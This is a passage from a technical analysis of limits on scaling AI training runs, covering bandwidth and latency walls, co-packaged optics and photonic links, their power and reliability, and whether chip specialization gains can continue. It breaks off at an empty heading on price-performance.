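Utilization declines gradually at first. In their full simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the threshold at 80 percent of the utilization a single GPU can sustain. H100s fall below it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixtures of experts. Once bandwidth is the bottleneck, using ten times as many GPUs on the same model still trains it about five times as fast.

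Substituting the two minimums into the result shows how the limit depends on the hardware:

limit ∝ (batch size / depth × run length × network bandwidth² × memory bandwidth / C²)²

Doubling arithmetic speed, C, with the same memory and network would lower the limit 16-fold. From the A100 server to the H100 server, arithmetic sped up 3.2-fold but memory only 2.2-fold and the network 2-fold, so the limit fell from 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Narrower number formats raise the limit if they also apply to the data sent through memory and the network. Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles C, but it also doubles how many numbers memory and links can carry per second, which would raise the limit fourfold. In practice the gain would be smaller because laboratories keep some gradients in higher precision.

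### The latency wall near 10³¹ FLOP

A laboratory can add bandwidth by buying more chips and links, but it cannot shorten a chain of operations that must happen in order. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two more on the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices, and double it to allow for network delays. A step through 100 blocks then takes at least

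4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At four million tokens per step, the model trains on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 430 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. Training a model of that size takes 120 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴)², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A run of this size would use its chips poorly. Keeping every pipeline stage busy would make each step about three times as long, which would cut the number of weights to a third and the compute to a ninth. The largest run at good utilization is therefore about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth.

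### The assumptions that matter most

Both limits depend on the square of run length and the square of the ratio between batch size and depth, so a modest change in either can change the limits a lot.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the bandwidth limit | Effect on the latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months instead of three | 9× higher | 9× higher |
| Twice the batch size | 4× higher | 4× higher |
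| Half as many layers, each wider | 4× higher | 4× higher |
| 200 tokens per weight instead of 20 | 10× lower | 10× lower |
| Delays ten times shorter | None | 100× higher |

Three months is currently a reasonable length for a training run, but Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a laboratory that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On those figures, extending runs from three months to nine could raise the limits about ninefold, and extending them further wouldn't help.

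The assumption about depth rests on weaker evidence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from models DeepMind trained in 2022 that the number of layers grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights. They found little research on how much quality a wider, shallower model would lose. Their assumption of 20 tokens per weight is generous by current practice, since many laboratories train smaller models on far more data. They also ignore chip failures and assume that tokens spread evenly over the experts. They consider their simplified estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

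### How close the frontier is

As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are uncertain because companies don't publish details of their largest runs.

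Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The projected date for training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP depends on the starting point of the projection.

| Starting point | Growth per year | 10²⁸ FLOP reached |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5× | Mid-2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5× | Early 2028 |
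| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.8×, the rate from Grok 4 to Astra | Mid-2030 |

The last row relies on two uncertain estimates, so it suggests only that the old trend may not hold. At fivefold growth, the latency wall would be another four to five years away.

Computing capacity supports a date of 2028 or later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 35 percent of its peak BF16 speed, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could just reach 10²⁸ FLOP in that time. However, companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who considers it unrealistic to release a model 100 times larger every two years, because capacity would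 have to grow tenfold a year. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

### Measurements on large clusters

Published measurements cover far fewer chips than the millions in the model. The largest Llama 3 model had lower utilization in Meta's training run than in later benchmarks on about a seventh as many H100s. The benchmarks also used newer software, so cluster size explains only part of the difference.

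Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BaGuaLu-2*, report that efficiency did not fall with scale. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 128 to 12,288 chips from an unnamed vendor. MFU averaged 33 percent across cluster sizes and was 35 percent on the largest cluster. But the model grew with the cluster, from 188 billion weights to just over a trillion, and the number of data-parallel copies rose from 16 to 768. Zhai and colleagues note that larger clusters need proportionally more input data to keep the chips busy. If they had kept the batch fixed, each copy would have received 1/48 as much data. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model can make good use of such large batches, and the 10²⁸ limit depends on the answer.

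All these tests split the weight matrices only two ways, as one would expect given how much traffic tensor parallelism generates. The links between servers have about a sixteenth of the bandwidth available within a server.

They also encountered a problem that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out. In about 3 percent of training steps on 512 chips, the busiest experts received so many tokens that chips could run out of memory. Each crash delayed training by 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Their software avoids these crashes by adjusting memory use for each microbatch.

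The largest reported run gives only indirect evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra for 90 to 120 days on about 100,000 GPUs. If they were GB200s, training with 10²⁷ FLOP would imply 39 to 51 percent utilization at BF16 peak, or half that at FP8 peak. Much smaller clusters reach similar utilization. But analysts often estimate training compute by assuming a typical utilization, so the agreement may be circular. Infobae also reports that NVIDIA's chief executive expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. That is about a sixth of the GPU count at the modeled threshold, although each of the newer chips is faster.

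### Faster links and less traffic

Larger scale-up domains directly ease the bandwidth limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to H100 clusters and recorded where utilization fell below their 80 percent threshold.

| Cluster | Dense models, FLOP | Mixtures of experts, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
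| Scale-up links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Shorter delays and infinite network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Cutting delays tenfold and extending scale-up links across a whole cluster would help much more together than either would alone, because removing one bottleneck soon exposes the other. A tenfold cut in delays is probably close to the best that current technology allows, since it would make communication between GPUs only a few times slower than a memory access. Cluster-wide scale-up links are also hypothetical. NVIDIA's current racks join 72 GPUs, and optical links could extend scale-up connections beyond a single rack.

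Cost may limit the size of training runs before bandwidth does. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

Laboratories can also design networks that send less data. For Qwen3-235B on GB200s in four-bit inference, *LatentMoE* calculates that exchanging tokens between experts takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Larger batches don't change this ratio, because both times grow with the number of tokens. Compressing each token's vector to a quarter of its length would cut both the traffic and the experts' arithmetic to a quarter, so the ratio would stay the same. Lowering it requires wider experts or faster links.

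In NVIDIA's recommended version, the additional experts per token cancel this saving in traffic. Even the version that keeps the saving would do little to raise the 10³¹ limit, because compression doesn't change the number of layers or steps. Compression is more useful for mixture-of-experts models at today's scale, where communication already takes a large share of the time.

### Larger batches and less frequent synchronization

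Faster growth in the critical batch size would raise the threshold more than any of the simulated hardware changes. With DeepSeek's rule in place of the sixth-root rule, the simulated threshold for dense models on ordinary H100 servers rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Mixtures of experts could also help if they tolerate large enough batches. In the simplified formula, the batch has to grow faster than the square root of the number of experts, because each expert receives only a share of the tokens. Optimizers that use the curvature of the loss might also allow larger batches, but nobody has shown that they are practical for the largest models.

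Another approach is to synchronize less often. Groups of chips train separate copies of the model for many steps before combining their changes. If they combine them every 100 steps, the gradient traffic between groups falls about 100-fold, which makes it easier to spread a run over several data centers. But the chips within each group must still exchange partial sums and layer outputs at every step. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of data than it would in an ordinary run. Very large batches cause much the same problem, because both methods try to learn from more data in parallel.

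### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because the model's attempts at a task don't depend on one another. The chips that generate them can sit in small, separate groups. They occasionally receive updated weights and send back text, which uses little bandwidth. In Beam's reinforcement learning, about four-fifths of the GPUs generated text, so only the rest needed the tight connections of a training cluster.

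The share of operations that moves out of the cluster is smaller, because generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it. If the laboratory trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations and the training cluster performs the rest. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 77 percent, and the limits on tightly coupled training would then allow a total run more than four times as large.

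Long attempts add a separate delay. At 200 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes more than eight minutes, so only about 15,500 rounds can run one after another in three months. A lab can start new attempts before the current update is finished, but the model then trains on attempts by an older version of itself.

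## Co-packaged optics and photonic links

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, extending scale-up links across a whole cluster made the largest efficient training run 20 times as large. Copper cables cannot provide such links, because the fastest ones reach only a meter or two. Optical fiber reaches much farther, but converting signals between electricity and light takes energy. Co-packaged optics put the converters in the same package as the switch or processor, which cuts the conversion energy by about 65 to 80 percent. In today's networks, this frees only 2 to 4 percent of a cluster's power. The larger potential gain comes from connecting more chips at full speed.

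### Why copper holds a domain to one rack

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and it weakens faster at higher data rates, so faster links need shorter cables. Passive copper reaches about one meter at about 200 gigabits per second per lane, according to Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025) in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*. They work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links, but CableLabs (2026) gives the same figure. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives a maximum of two meters. Bernadskiy and colleagues expect a reach of only tens of centimeters at 448 gigabits per second. Chips called retimers can restore the signal along the way, but they use additional power.

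Higher speeds are also getting harder to achieve. The bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up link, grew 11-fold over five generations, mostly because the speed of each lane rose from 20 to 200 gigabits per second. The number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36. Rubin keeps the same lane speed but sends data in both directions over the same wires. Adding lanes is difficult because they leave through the edge of the chip package. Doubling a package's width and length quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge, and HBM takes up part of that edge.

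The table shows how NVIDIA's domains have grown. Link speeds in the first three rows come from Sun (2025), in *NVIDIA System*, and are halved to count one direction. The exception is Rubin's speed, which is derived from the 1.67-fold increase given in *Mixture-of-Kittens*. NVIDIA originally advertised 1,800 gigabytes per second for Rubin. The sizes of the announced systems come from The Decoder.

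| System | GPUs in the domain | Bandwidth per GPU, each way | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | Copper |
| GB200 or GB300 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | Copper |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | Copper |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack (announced) | 144 | – | Copper |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (announced) | 576 | – | Copper and optics |
| Feynman NVL1152 (announced) | 1,152 | – | Copper and optics |

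NVIDIA connects every GPU in a domain to a single layer of switches, so any two GPUs can communicate at full bandwidth, but the domain cannot have more GPUs than a switch has ports. Google instead connects each TPU to its neighbors in a grid whose edges wrap around. The grid scales to thousands of chips, but messages between distant chips must pass through others. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that the grid works well when chips exchange data around a ring, but can become congested with the less predictable traffic between experts in mixture-of-experts models.

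### How a bit crosses an optical link

In a switch with pluggable optical modules, data leave the chip through a SerDes, a circuit that combines many slow internal signals into a few fast ones. Each signal crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of circuit board to a module at the front of the switch. It can lose 22 decibels on the way, leaving about 1/160 of its power, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module reconstructs the bits. A driver circuit then amplifies the signal, and a modulator uses it to vary the intensity of laser light entering a fiber. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into a current, and an amplifier and another DSP restore the signal before it crosses a second circuit board to the receiving chip.

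With co-packaged optics, the driver, modulator and detector sit in an optical engine a few centimeters or less from the chip. The signal loses only about 4 decibels, leaving 40 percent of its power. The engine therefore needs no DSP, which accounts for nearly half the power of some pluggable modules, and the chip can use a simpler SerDes. The laser usually stays outside the package, in a unit that technicians can replace. According to a presentation for NVIDIA (Shainer, 2025), co-packaged optics use two lasers per 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth, compared with eight in pluggable modules.

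One picojoule per bit is the same as one watt per terabit per second, so published power figures convert directly into energy per bit.

| Source of the figures | Pluggable, pJ per bit | Co-packaged, pJ per bit | Includes the chip's own SerDes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Spectrum-X switches | 15.6 | 3.1 | No |
| Meta, tests of Broadcom's switches | 18.8 | 6.8 | No |
| Patel and colleagues, estimate for NVIDIA's Quantum-X | 20–21 | 5–6 | No |
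| Bernadskiy and colleagues | 21 | 12 | Yes |

The first row assumes ports of 1.6 terabits per second, for which NVIDIA gives 25 watts with pluggable modules and 5 watts with co-packaged optics. The saving in the last row is smaller partly because Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5 picojoules for the same powerful SerDes in both cases. Lightmatter's own design stacks the chip directly on top of the optics, less than 0.1 millimeters away. Lightmatter claims this design uses 2.3 picojoules per bit for the optics and laser, plus 1 to 2 for a short-range SerDes.

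### Power saved in a large cluster

Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs, with three layers of switches in its scale-out network, would draw 435 megawatts. Pluggable modules would use 17 of those megawatts, so eliminating their energy use entirely would save only 4 percent of the cluster's power. The whole network would use about 9 percent of the cluster's power.

| Scale-out network | Network power, MW | Power freed, MW | Share of the cluster's power |
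|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable modules, three layers | 39 | – | – |
| Pluggable modules without DSPs, three layers | 33 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Co-packaged optics, three layers | 30 | 9 | 2% |
| Co-packaged optics, two layers | 20 | 19 | 4% |

In the three-layer network, co-packaging cuts the power used by pluggable modules by 84 percent, but the optical engines and lasers raise the switches' power by 23 percent. The 9 megawatts saved would run 4,100 more GPUs at about 2.2 kilowatts each, including each GPU's share of the power used by everything else. An early deployment points to a similar saving. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* that the cloud company Lambda saves 3 kilowatts per rack, which is 2 percent of what each 72-GPU rack would draw in this example.

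The saving doubles if the operator can remove a layer of switches. A network with L layers of k-port switches can connect at most this many GPUs:

maximum GPUs = 2 × (k/2)^L

With 128 ports per switch, two layers connect 8,192 GPUs. NVIDIA's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second, which raises the two-layer limit to 131,072 GPUs. The 200,000-GPU cluster would still need three layers, unless the operator split each port into several slower ones. Removing a layer isn't purely a gain from co-packaged optics, because switches with pluggable modules can also have many ports.

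Energy per bit matters more in the scale-up domain, which has nine times as much bandwidth per GPU. In a GB200 rack, each of the 72 GPUs can send and receive 7.2 terabits per second through the switches. At full load, the links carry

72 × 2 × 7.2 = 1,037 terabits per second

This is how much power they would use with each technology, compared with the rack's total of about 120 kilowatts. Bernadskiy and colleagues treat 5 picojoules per bit as roughly equal to copper.

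| Link technology | pJ per bit | Power, kW | Relative to rack power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5 | 5 | 4% |
| Pluggable modules | 21 | 22 | 18% |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 | 12 | 10% |
| Optics stacked under the chip (Lightmatter's claim) | 4.3 | 4 | 4% |

NVIDIA gave a similar figure in 2024, saying that pluggable modules would have added 20 kilowatts to the rack. Co-packaged optics would add about 7 kilowatts over copper, or 6 percent of the rack's power. To save energy overall, they would have to allow a larger domain that makes the system at least 6 percent faster. Only Lightmatter's figure is low enough for optics to match copper.

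### What a larger domain gains

A larger domain helps most when it takes traffic between experts off the scale-out network. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) consider a GPU that sends each of 512 tokens to eight experts in DeepSeek-V3. The tokens and the returning results total 117 megabytes. Transferring them takes 1.2 milliseconds over the scale-out network, at 100 gigabytes per second, and 0.13 milliseconds over NVLink on Blackwell.

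The gain shrinks once the domain holds a whole group of experts. Xu and colleagues calculate that training one copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes 1,024 accelerators, from 16 pipeline stages multiplied by a 64-way split of the experts. Pipeline stages exchange little data, so only the 64 accelerators that share experts need very fast links to one another, which one 72-GPU rack already provides. Inference needs smaller groups, with 32 accelerators for DeepSeek-V3's prefill and 16 for Llama 3.1 405B.

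Most current models fit in the memory of a single rack. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, or 7 percent of the memory in a GB300 rack. Linking several racks into one domain helps mainly if a laboratory spreads a model's experts across more GPUs or serves very long contexts. For example, giving each of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer its own GPU would require four racks with 64 working GPUs each. If tokens were spread evenly, three-quarters of the expert traffic would then cross between racks.

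Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter claim larger gains. They calculate that the company's optics would train mixtures of experts with more than a trillion weights 2.7 times as fast as an electrical design would, but they modeled a system that doesn't exist yet. They also cite measurements in which expert communication took 47 percent of the forward pass, even on links as fast as Blackwell's. Eliminating that communication would make the forward pass only 1/(1 − 0.47) = 1.9 times as fast. The gain of 2.7 therefore probably depends on a baseline that sends much of this traffic over the slower scale-out network. The gain would be smaller against software like NVIDIA's, which already overlaps most transfers with calculations.

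### Optical circuit switches in decode

An ordinary switch reads each packet's address and forwards the packet to its destination. An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fiber to another without turning it into an electrical signal. This removes the delay of electronic switching, but changing the connections takes too long to do between tokens. Google introduced optical circuit switches to AI clusters with its TPU v4, mainly for training.

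Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, propose setting the connections once for each model. They point out that a model's division among chips determines which chips must communicate, even though the amount of data changes from token to token. The time for each exchange is approximately

time = number of phases × delay per phase + data / bandwidth

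In decode, network delay dominates the time an exchange takes. Bernadskiy and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model with five trillion weights, split over 512 accelerators. When the model serves one user, every accelerator takes part in an exchange of only four kilobytes in each layer. Sending that data at 900 gigabytes per second would take five nanoseconds, while they put the delay of a scale-up network at 100 to 250 nanoseconds. More bandwidth would therefore make almost no difference. Engineers can use spare ports to create shortcuts between distant accelerators, which reduces the number of phases in the exchange.

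In simulations of a 576-accelerator domain, this design delivered up to 65 percent more tokens per second per user and up to 119 percent better energy efficiency than a packet-switched network. The packet-switched network had only a quarter as much bandwidth between its upper switches as below them, which may account for part of the gain. Nobody has built the system at this scale. Most of the team works for Salience Labs, a startup that develops optical switches.

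Co-packaged optics cannot shorten the time light takes to travel through fiber, which is about five nanoseconds per meter. A 50-meter link between racks therefore adds 250 nanoseconds, as much as the whole delay of a slower scale-up network. The model with five trillion weights needs 513 exchanges per token, most of them in sequence. Even if each exchange crossed the fiber only once, transit would add 0.13 milliseconds per token, and exchanges with several phases would multiply that delay. Serving a user 500 tokens per second leaves only two milliseconds per token for all the work. Sequential steps also set the latency wall in training. NVIDIA says that co-packaging reduces network delays by up to 10 percent, which would help little with either limit.

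### Products in late 2026

So far, NVIDIA has shipped co-packaged optics only in scale-out switches. Lockwood reports that Lambda began using NVIDIA's Quantum-X Photonics switches in production with GB300 racks in June 2026. NVIDIA says its Ethernet version, Spectrum-X Photonics, is in full production, and names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first customers.

Broadcom started earlier. A switch from Micas Networks that uses Broadcom's Bailly chip went into volume production in 2025, according to Converge Digest. The next version, Davisson, doubles the bandwidth to 102.4 terabits per second. Broadcom was shipping samples of it to early customers, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

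NVIDIA has announced optical NVLink but not yet released it. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to introduce it with the Rubin Ultra NVL576, which spans several racks. Wccftech instead expects the first co-packaged optics for NVIDIA's GPUs in 2028, with the Feynman generation (*NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*). NVIDIA has confirmed that Feynman will offer both copper and co-packaged optical links.

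Huawei accepted the power consumption of pluggable modules. Its Cloud Matrix design connects up to 384 accelerators in a fully optical scale-up domain, with more than a petabit per second of total bandwidth. Lightmatter, Ayar Labs and Celestial AI are developing optical links for processors. Celestial AI has estimated that its sales could reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues think these sales will come mainly from links for Amazon's Trainium 4 chips.

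These products differ from optical computers, which use light to do the arithmetic itself. Chen and colleagues include both photonic links and photonic computing fabrics in their plan for more efficient AI hardware, but the two face different problems. A link only has to deliver digital bits intact, and the chips at each end calculate as before. Optical computers are usually analog and have the same noise and conversion problems as other analog chips. Progress in optical links is therefore weak evidence that optical computing will succeed.

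### Reliability and repair

Meta has published the most detailed reliability data, from a test of 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches. The test covered about 15 million hours, counting each 400-gigabit port separately, but the switches ran for only 325 days. Patel and colleagues report an average of 2.6 million port-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules. At those rates, a network with a million such ports would have a failure about every 2.6 hours with co-packaged optics and every 30 to 60 minutes with pluggable modules. The figure for co-packaged optics is a rough estimate because it implies only about six failures in the test. NVIDIA claims a 15-fold improvement for its own switches, far more than the 2.6-fold to 5-fold in Meta's data.

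By March 2026, Meta had passed 50 million device-hours in a second phase of testing. Its engineer Drew Alduino said that early results still favored co-packaged optics but that the data were evolving, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). Laboratory tests may also miss problems in a working data center, such as dust and temperature changes.

When co-packaged optics do fail, the consequences can be worse. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, while a fault inside the package may disconnect 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each and require replacing the whole switch. Reports of Meta's tests differ on how often such failures occurred. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06 percent for failures that technicians could not repair on site, whereas Converge Digest quotes Alduino as saying there had been none after 15 million device-hours. Alduino considered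 link interruptions more important than failed parts, since even a brief reset can disrupt a training run.

Lasers are often the first part to fail, which is why most designs keep them outside the package. NVIDIA's 144-port Quantum-X switch has 18 replaceable laser modules, so each failure affects eight ports until someone replaces the module. Lumentum's *Reliability Becomes the New Currency* reports fewer than one failure per billion hours for the lasers that the company later developed into its modules. The figure comes from the manufacturer and describes lasers used in long-distance and submarine cables.

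Manufacturing adds another risk because one bad engine can spoil an expensive package. Davisson has 16 optical engines, so if each had a 1 percent chance of failing during assembly, 15 percent of the packages would contain at least one faulty engine. NVIDIA tests its engines before attaching them to the switch chip, which catches existing faults but not damage from assembly.

### The case for copper and pluggable modules

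Co-packaged optics save little money in scale-out networks. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines for a Quantum-X switch cost about $36,000, half as much as equivalent pluggable modules. If the switch vendor adds its usual 60 percent margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000, more than for the modules. For buyers who would otherwise pay a premium for NVIDIA's own modules, co-packaging cuts the total cost of a cluster by 3 percent with three layers of switches and by up to 7 percent with two.

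An operator can get about two-thirds of the three-layer power saving by removing the DSPs from pluggable modules instead of co-packaging the optics. The switch and module must then match closely, but technicians can still replace the module. Pluggable modules also follow common standards, so operators can buy them from competing suppliers, while a switch with built-in optics ties the buyer to one vendor for both. For these reasons, Patel and colleagues expect slow adoption of co-packaged optics in scale-out networks and see scale-up links as the main market.

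Copper remains the cheaper and better-tested choice within a rack. Engineers can keep using it for longer by attaching cables directly to the chip package, which avoids signal losses in the circuit board and may allow 448 gigabits per second per lane. According to Alduino, copper approaches its practical limits above 144 accelerators, and domains of more than 256 will probably need optics. Current mixture-of-experts models gain most of the benefit of a larger domain well below those sizes, so optical scale-up will be worthwhile mainly if laboratories design models that need larger domains.

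## One-time gains or a repeatable trend

Chip designers can move from 16-bit to four-bit arithmetic only once, and several other large gains of the past decade were also one-time steps. Some researchers therefore expect the gains from co-design to run out. Others point out that engineers have so far replaced each exhausted technique with a new one. The price-performance of NVIDIA's leading chips rose by about 49 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, which supports the second view, but a few large steps account for much of that rise.

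### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, make a detailed case that specialization runs out. They split a chip's improvement into two factors:

improvement = gain from better transistors × specialization return

The specialization return covers everything designers do with a given set of transistors, including algorithms, software and circuit design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated the other factor, a chip's potential, with a model built from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model predicts this potential from the chip's manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They credit any improvement beyond that prediction to specialization.

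| Application | Rise in performance | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Bitcoin mining chips | about 600× | about 2× |
| Video decoding chips | 64× | Below 1 for the best chips |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| AlexNet on FPGAs | 24× | up to 6× |
| VGG-16 on FPGAs | 9× | up to 6× |

AlexNet and VGG-16 are image-recognition networks, and FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A return below 1 means a newer chip made poorer use of its transistors than the oldest chip in the comparison.

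Bitcoin mining shows the pattern best. The best mining chips deliver about 600,000 times the performance per unit of area of an ordinary CPU. Moving to dedicated chips gave a factor of about 1,000. Those chips then improved 600-fold, but better transistors account for a factor of about 300 in that improvement. Miners compute one fixed function, which can be laid out in hardware in only a limited number of ways. The one algorithmic improvement that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention gave a one-time gain of 20 percent.

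Neural networks had the highest returns after that kind of switch because the field was new and researchers were still finding better algorithms. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these returns to level off as the field matured, which had already happened among the fastest FPGA designs. The paper projects that the performance of FPGAs running these networks would improve only another 2.1-fold to 3.4-fold by the end of transistor scaling.

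The paper also gives theoretical reasons for a limit. Designers can simplify a circuit, split the work among parallel copies, or build special circuits for particular steps. Simplification ends when only the necessary parts remain. Parallel copies need more transistors, and on a large chip the power limit may prevent all of them from running at once. Special circuits become impractical as they cover more of the calculation. In the extreme case, a circuit looks up every answer in a table, which takes 256 entries for two four-bit inputs but 4.3 billion for two 16-bit inputs.

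Dividing peak throughput by transistor count gives a rough version of the specialization return for NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA gives 21.1 billion transistors for Volta.

| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s per billion transistors | TFLOP/s per billion transistors in the narrowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|
| Volta, 2017 | 5.9 | 5.9 (16-bit) |
| Hopper, 2022 | 12.4 | 25 (FP8) |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 12.0 | 48 (FP4) |
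| Rubin, 2026 | 11.9 | 104 (FP4) |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the return doubled by 2022 and has not risen since. It rose 18-fold if each chip is measured in its narrowest format, but most of that gain came from narrower numbers, which cannot shrink much further. The main exception is Rubin's extra gain in FP4.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistor scaling would end with the 5-nanometer process, but transistor density was still rising with Rubin in 2026. This continued scaling has postponed the limit they predicted but has not weakened their argument about specialization.

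In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues are more optimistic about the size of the remaining gains, but they expect them to be uneven and sporadic. In their best-known example, a program that multiplies two large matrices takes about seven hours in Python and 0.41 seconds after thorough optimization, a speedup of more than 60,000 times. The final version reaches about 40 percent of the processor's peak performance, so further tuning on the same machine could make it at most 2.5 times faster. A programmer who started from well-written code would have gained far less.

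### Why new gains may keep appearing

Researchers can change a neural network's calculation to suit the hardware because the network only has to produce good answers, whereas a Bitcoin miner has to compute one exact function. They have used numbers with fewer bits despite the rounding errors, compressed the key-value cache to reduce memory traffic, and sent each token through only a few experts. A method that holds the calculation fixed would miss such gains.

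Engineers have also moved from one bottleneck to the next. Volta reduced instruction overhead, and later chips used narrower number formats. Blackwell joined two dies in one package and 72 GPUs in one rack. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured individual chips, so their method would not capture the benefit of connecting many chips at full speed.

Workloads also keep changing. In August 2026, the benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on more than 1,000 chips added agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps and calls other programs. The older tests used single prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, while the new one has long contexts that the model reuses from step to step. Such a shift creates new opportunities for co-design, but it can also make existing chips less suitable, so some later gains only restore lost efficiency. Chips with weights fixed in silicon are the most exposed to this risk.

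At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally said he expected Huang's law to continue. According to Merritt's account, he named simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication as sources of further gains. Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic confirmed his expectation about formats but used up most of the remaining gains from them. Sparsity has mostly disappointed in practice. Memory and communication remain the most promising of the three, because moving data takes most of a chip's energy.

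### Which gains engineers can repeat

| Source of gain | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More arithmetic per instruction | Spent | Instruction overhead is only about 11 percent of a current GPU's energy |
| Narrower number formats | Partly spent | Four bits is near the floor, but some laboratories still train in BF16 or FP8 |
| Structured sparsity | Partly spent | Chips support it, but networks often lose accuracy without retraining |
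| Larger scale-up domains | Partly spent | One 72-GPU rack already holds most current models |
| Denser manufacturing | Renewable | Transistor counts still rise, though voltage and wire capacitance barely fall |
| Larger packages and more power | Renewable | Designers can add dies and watts, but buyers pay for both |
| Faster memory | Renewable | Each generation of HBM adds bandwidth, at a rising cost |
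| Software tuning | Renewable | Each new chip needs new software |
| Networks designed to suit the hardware | Renewable | Researchers keep changing the networks |

The renewable gains are mostly slower or more expensive than the ones that NVIDIA has already used.

Software tuning can speed up each new chip, but its gains do not accumulate from one chip to the next. Suppose every new chip starts at 20 percent utilization and reaches 40 percent after two years of tuning, while peak throughput rises 2.5-fold per generation. Tuning then doubles each chip's speed, but a fully tuned chip is still only 2.5 times as fast as its fully tuned predecessor. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that new software made GB200s up to five times as fast in four months on tasks that need quick responses. Such a large, rapid gain suggests that the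 original software was far from the hardware's limit.

### Price-performance

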